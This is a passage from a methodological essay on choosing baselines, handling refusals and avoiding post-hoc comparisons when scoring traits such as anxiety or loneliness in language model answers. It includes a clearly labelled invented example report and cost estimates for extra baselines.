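A baseline for one trait may be badly wrong for another. The unmodified model that Feng and colleagues tested scored 13 for nervousness and 91 for compassion. Averaging the two scores would give a single baseline of 52, which is off by about 39 points for each trait.

The same problem arises when comparing scores within a single trait. The models in the picture-story study averaged nearly 6 for investment in relationships, but only 4.60 on the card showing a silhouette against a bright window. If irrelevant stories averaged 5 on this scale, the models would score above the baseline overall but below it on that card.

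The choice of neutral condition also matters. *When AI Takes the Couch* compared warm and neutral interviewers in two experiments and found differences in opposite directions. In the experiment that ended with the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, warm sessions averaged 50.6 motifs and neutral ones 38.4. In the experiment on conversation history, warm sessions had slightly fewer motifs than neutral ones, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% interval −0.55 to 0.01), and Gemini had by far the largest drop. The paper reports both results, but a study with only one of these experiments could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one it ran.

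Answer length may explain part of the gap in motifs between the neutral and warm interviews. The neutral interviewer asked for six to ten sentences per answer, while the warm one asked for eight to twelve. If answers were at the midpoints of those ranges, the neutral ones would be 20% shorter, and they contained 24% fewer motifs. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the boundary interviewer also asked for eight to twelve sentences and those sessions averaged 40.1 motifs. Length is also unlikely to explain the much larger gap in anxiety scores.

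An average also doesn't show how widely individual scores vary. The warm sessions' average of 13.1 is in the moderate range for people, but 32% of those sessions scored in the severe range and 20% scored below moderate. This spread hardly matters for the comparison with the neutral sessions, because nearly all of them scored zero. If the neutral scores had varied as widely around an average of 10, a single session's score would be weak evidence of which interviewer had produced it.

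### Refusals and unusable answers

When the model declined the whole GAD-7 in one boundary session, the data showed a score of zero. The researchers changed it to a missing answer, which didn't affect the average because the other boundary sessions also scored zero. But if the model had refused in five of the 25 warm sessions and the researchers had counted those refusals as zeros, an average of 13.1 in the other 20 would have fallen to 10.5.

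Readers also need to know which models refused to rate a text. In the preprint by Dzega and colleagues, the footnote about judges that declined to rate two benchmark stories has the placeholder "[model names]" instead of their names and refers readers to an appendix for details. The main text therefore doesn't show whether any of the four final judges had refused to rate a story about intimacy or violence.

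Rules about which answers count as usable can also affect the result. Csigó and Cserey report that they wrote their fallback prompt because some pilot answers described no concrete thing, but they do not report how many trials they ran or what the models said. A model that replies "a symmetrical pattern of ink" has arguably answered the question. Replacing that answer with one written "as a human test-taker" makes the record easier to code but less typical of the model.

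### Comparisons chosen after the results

A researcher with several baselines can report the one that gives the largest difference, so it helps to name the main comparison before scoring. *When AI Takes the Couch* designates seven comparisons as primary, and four remained significant after their p-values were adjusted for the number of tests. For anxiety, the primary comparison was between the warm and boundary interviewers. The neutral interviewer would have been a better baseline, though the conclusion would have been the same.

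How a scorer is selected can also bias the evidence for it. Dzega and colleagues chose the four judges that agreed best with human experts, then reported that agreement for the same 90 stories, so the published correlations are probably slightly too high. Testing the chosen judges on new stories would remove this bias.

Researchers also choose which results to discuss. The battery in the therapy study included a questionnaire about mystical experiences that other researchers have used to study the effects of the hallucinogen psilocybin. Gemini Pro and both modes of Grok scored the maximum of 150 when they received one item at a time. The paper reports these scores but describes dissociation and shame as the most extreme outputs in the battery.

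The mystical-experience scores are close to an unplanned baseline. Few readers would conclude that Grok has had mystical experiences, so its score suggests that this procedure can give the maximum to a model that lacks the property. Grok wasn't agreeing with everything, since it scored only 7 out of 21 for anxiety in the same format. Still, anyone who treats the shame scores as evidence about a model should explain why they don't treat the mystical-experience scores the same way.

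Publishing the scores for individual answers lets other people check such choices. The therapy study has published its scores, which should resolve a discrepancy in its results. The study reports in one place that asking models to restate their answers in a more balanced way reduced the motifs by 28%, and in another that it reduced them by 36.6%. The adjusted p-value for this comparison is seven times the p-value reported with the 36.6% figure, which suggests that this figure came from the final analysis.

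### An example report

The invented study below reuses the earlier example in which 40 answers averaged 6.1 for loneliness and passages on similar subjects averaged 4.9. The other figures are new.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot's answers about itself express more loneliness than other writing on similar subjects |
| What counts as loneliness | Wanting company and lacking it; being alone by choice or describing an empty place does not count |
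| Model | One named version, default settings, memory off, a new chat for each question |
| Questions | 43, with the wording fixed in advance and one answer to each |
| Scorer | A judge model from another company, scale from 1 to 10, average of three calls, no information about the author |
| Missing answers | Two refusals and one incoherent answer, left out along with their matched passages |
| Raw score | 6.1 |
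| Main baseline, chosen in advance | Passages of the same length on similar subjects: average 4.9, with 80% between 2.7 and 7.1 |
| **Main result** | **1.2 points above the baseline (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0)** |
| Null response | One fixed sentence after every question: 1.8 |
| Random text | Passages of the same length on unrelated subjects: 2.4 |
| Neutral prompt | The same chatbot answering 40 matched questions: 2.2 |
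| Another model | A second chatbot answering the same questions: 5.8, a difference of 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) |
| If the three missing answers count as 1 | Average 5.7, difference from the main baseline 0.8 |
| Conclusion | The answers sound somewhat lonelier than similar writing, with no clear difference from the second chatbot |
| Data | All questions, answers, passages and individual scores |

A journalist could take three very different headlines from this table. The chatbot scored 6.1 out of 10 for loneliness, which sounds high. It scored 1.2 points higher than similar writing, a real but modest difference, and 0.3 points higher than another chatbot, which could easily be chance. Of these figures, only the 1.2-point difference tests the claim in the table's first row.

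The baseline's spread shows how much individual passages vary, which the interval doesn't. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the passages on similar subjects score above 6.1. A single chatbot answer with a score of 6 would therefore be unremarkable, even though the chatbot's average is higher than the passages' average.

Replacing the questions with neutral prompts lowered the chatbot's score by 3.9 points, the largest effect in the table. The second chatbot's score suggests that other chatbots would react to the questions in much the same way. A researcher therefore couldn't use these results to claim that this chatbot is unusually lonely, but could still use them to judge whether users will read lonely-sounding answers.

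### What extra baselines cost

Scoring more texts is cheap. Scoring the example's 240 usable texts takes 720 calls to the judge, compared with 120 for the chatbot's answers alone. If each call uses 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a million tokens cost $5, all 720 calls cost about $2.50.

Larger studies could also add a baseline with few extra ratings or model calls. Dzega and colleagues had four judges rate each of 945 stories three times, for 11,340 ratings in total. Adding 63 irrelevant stories, as many as one model wrote, would have added 756 ratings, or 7%. In GenPT, scoring one persona takes only ten calls, one for each of the eight picture stories, one for the inkblots and one for the sentences. Adding a persona that gave irrelevant answers would have taken ten more calls for each scoring model.

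Preparing baselines mainly takes people's time. Finding and checking 40 passages on similar subjects might take ten minutes each, or nearly seven hours. Matched neutral questions also take time to write, and somebody has to check that the replies are similar in length and form. A fixed sentence takes a minute to write, but it rules out only the possibility that the judge gives high scores to any text.

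The passages on similar subjects are still worth the seven hours, because comparing the chatbot only with the fixed sentence would have given a difference of 4.3 points instead of 1.2. If the claim is that one model has more of the trait than another, the researcher could leave out the unrelated passages. Permutation tests need no new texts or calls, so omitting them would save little time or money.

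Each additional baseline rules out fewer alternative explanations than the one before, and none of the comparisons in the example could show whether the chatbot was playing a lonely character. After the first two or three baselines, measuring loneliness in a second way would be a better use of time than adding another.
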